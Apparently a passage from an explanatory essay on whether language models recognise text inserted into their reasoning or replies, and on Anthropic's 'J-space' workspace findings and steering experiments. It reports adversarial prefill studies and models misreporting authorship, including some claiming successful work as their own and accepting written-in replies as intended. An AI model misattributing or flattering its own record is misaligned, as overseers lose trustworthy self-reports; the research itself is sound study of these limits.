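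Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these passages, depending on where they appeared in the conversation, and it never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful instructions, it recognised 95% of the passages researchers had placed in its reasoning. In a separate test, models asked only to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the alteration. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

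In about a quarter of the trials in which the passage was part of its reasoning or an earlier reply, Opus 4.5 also went back to its usual preference without recognising that the passage wasn't its own. A model can therefore depart from what someone has written for it even when it is wrong in what it says about who wrote it.

Wang and colleagues' results don't confirm that newer models consult their earlier states, because the researchers observed only what the models wrote. Many of the clues were in the text. Claude models recognised more of the inserted passages when another model had rewritten them in its own style, and Opus 4.5 sometimes mentioned formatting marks that software had accidentally left in a conversation. People can similarly tell from the handwriting that they didn't write a letter, without remembering what they had meant to write.

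In the same study, some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, behaved more like Nietzsche's governing class. They were more likely to claim a piece of programming work as their own if it had succeeded. This could be a reasonable inference, because a model that usually succeeds at such tasks has some reason to guess that a failed attempt came from another model. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such tendency, since it disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes.

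Other models also make mistakes about authorship. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that ten open models claimed, on average, to have intended 25.3% of the replies that had been written in for them. Rewording the question changed the models' answers.

### A workspace inside Claude

If a model can report some of its internal states, something must make those states available for report. Anthropic studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and that people become able to report a piece of information when it enters a small shared channel that many of those processes can use.

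The researchers looked for a similar channel in Claude. For each word in its vocabulary, they calculated which internal pattern makes Claude more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. They measured how much slight changes in an earlier layer affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. They call the set of patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical table of these effects. Only a few dozen of the patterns are strongly active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity.

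In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active in its J-space. When they replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, contrasts the J-space with a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it.

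The researchers also split patterns of the kind Lindsey had used for "bread" into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6–7% of a typical pattern by one statistical measure. When they swapped that part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept entered Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in only 5%. Someone could split the pattern for "bread" in the same way to see which part makes Claude accept the written-in word.

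### Commander, noticeboard or neither

Some patterns in the J-space work rather like orders. In one test, Claude had to choose between A and B after reading that its last choice of A had made it either happy or sad. The J-space contained words such as "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second. When the researchers swapped these patterns, Claude's choice reversed. In another test, Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", it wrote "the morning light". The replacement also changed the word before the rhyme, so the pattern was helping to guide the whole phrase.

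Much of Claude's work doesn't depend on J-space patterns. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its multi-step reasoning almost entirely failed.

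The J-space isn't much of a commander, because most of the network can work without it, and its contents are determined by the user's request and the rest of the network. It is more like a noticeboard in a restaurant kitchen. A slip that says "two soups" affects what the cooks do, and replacing it with "two salads" would change the meal. But the orders don't originate with the board, and the cooks can chop an onion without looking at it.

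The J-space has limited capacity. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were active there at any point. When a list of animals changed to a list of colours, the animals largely disappeared from the J-space after a single colour. On Gemes's view of ruling, parts of a system would compete for the J-space, among other resources, and whatever filled it would come closest to being the commander.

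Anthropic found that the J-space exists before the training that gives Claude its character, so it is not the part of Claude that says "I". But that training does change what appears in it. After this training, for example, the pattern for "BUT" becomes active when someone writes words for Claude that go against its preferences. This suggests that the mismatch can register in the J-space before anyone asks Claude whether it meant the words.

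Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the brain has limits. Global workspace theory describes separate processors that compete to enter the workspace and receive signals back from it in loops. Claude has no clearly separate processors of this kind, and information moves through its layers in one direction for each word. Anthropic published commentaries by outside experts, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Another of these experts, Neel Nanda, replicated some of the findings on an open model. *J-Space*, a blog post that reproduces a small example on another open model, concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them.

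### Claiming a word that someone else chose

Claude's mistake about "bread" has a human parallel in Wegner's shared-cursor experiment. In both cases, a matching thought or pattern came first, someone else produced the result, and the claim of authorship became stronger. This suggests that people and models can claim something they didn't produce if it fits what was already going on inside them.

Such states can still affect what Claude writes. Lindsey's pattern could not have caused the word "bread", but when Claude wrote its own couplet, replacing "fight" with "light" in its internal state changed what it wrote. So Claude may claim a reply as its own whether this kind of state guided the reply or merely accompanied it.
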